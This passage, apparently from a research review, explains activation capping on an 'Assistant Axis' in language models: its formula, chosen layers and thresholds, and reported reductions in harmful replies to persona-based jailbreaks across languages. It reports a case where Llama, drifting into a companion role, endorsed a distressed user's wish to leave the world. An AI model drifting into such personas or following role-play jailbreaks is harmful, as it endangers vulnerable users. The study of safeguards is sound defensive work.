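Little is known about how people respond to these choices. Obeso and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues all evaluate the text their systems produce or stop, not how readers behave. The complaint about Claude's interruptions that Axios reported is only anecdotal. A useful experiment would give people the same answer with a halt, a refusal or a marked dose, and record whether they acted on a wrong dose, found the right one or asked another chatbot.

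### Keeping hidden states in range

Activation capping also sets a boundary in hidden-state space, but when the model's state crosses it, the system corrects the state instead of stopping the output. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to stop a model from drifting out of its usual character as a helpful assistant.

They had models answer 240 questions in the roles of 275 characters, such as an editor, an oracle and a ghost, and also as themselves. They averaged the hidden states over each set of replies, then subtracted the average for full role-play from the average for ordinary replies. The result is a direction, v, that they call the Assistant Axis. If v has length 1, v·h measures how far a hidden state h lies towards the assistant end. Capping applies the following rule at every token:

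h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If v·h is at or above the threshold τ, the rule leaves the state h unchanged. Otherwise, it raises v·h to τ without changing h in directions perpendicular to v. For example, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, the state (5, 2) stays the same and (1, 2) becomes (3, 2).

The researchers had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded. They report that this is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably makes small changes to many ordinary tokens as well as large changes to unusual ones.

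Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, according to the paper, on 1,100 combinations of harmful questions and prompts that assign the model a harmful character. Anthropic's summary of the same work gives a reduction of roughly 50%. By either figure, at least 40% of the harmful replies remained, so capping can't replace a filter for the most dangerous content.

Lu and colleagues found no overall loss of ability on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. But they chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the balance between safety and ability may be a little worse on new material. None of the four tests covers fiction. Requests for a particular literary voice were among the requests that moved models away from the assistant end, so capping might make a model's fiction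 blander.

The best argument for capping rather than halting comes from conversations with simulated users in distress. In one, Llama gradually took on the role of a devoted companion and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model responded to the signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people. A halt would also have prevented the endorsement, but it would have left the user without a reply. The replay doesn't show how a person would have responded to the new answers, because it reused the original messages.

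Correction also makes sense because distance from the assistant is an imperfect sign of harm. The distance after a role-play prompt correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful replies to the next question. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved the model about equally far, but the demon prompt led to more harmful replies. A monitor that stopped output at that distance would interrupt both, while capping would let the angel role-play continue, perhaps in a less angelic style.

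Moving the model's hidden states further toward helpful-assistant behavior would do little to correct the fever answer. A model can give a wrong dose while behaving exactly like a helpful assistant, and the change adds no information about paracetamol. PCNET's gated correction does target factual errors, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

A threshold fitted to one group of users can also cause unnecessary corrections for another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the ordinary state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The average state was above the threshold calibrated on English only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the model's normal state, and the change would tend to be largest in languages with little text on the web. An operator who used the same threshold to halt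 replies could stop ordinary answers in most languages.

Yoo and colleagues did not test capping in those languages, so its effect on answer quality there is unknown. They did test steering, which adds a fixed amount of the axis to every hidden state, on role-play jailbreaks in nine languages. Strong steering towards the assistant end reduced the share of replies giving clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. The direction therefore seems to carry over fairly well, but the threshold needs separate calibration for each language.
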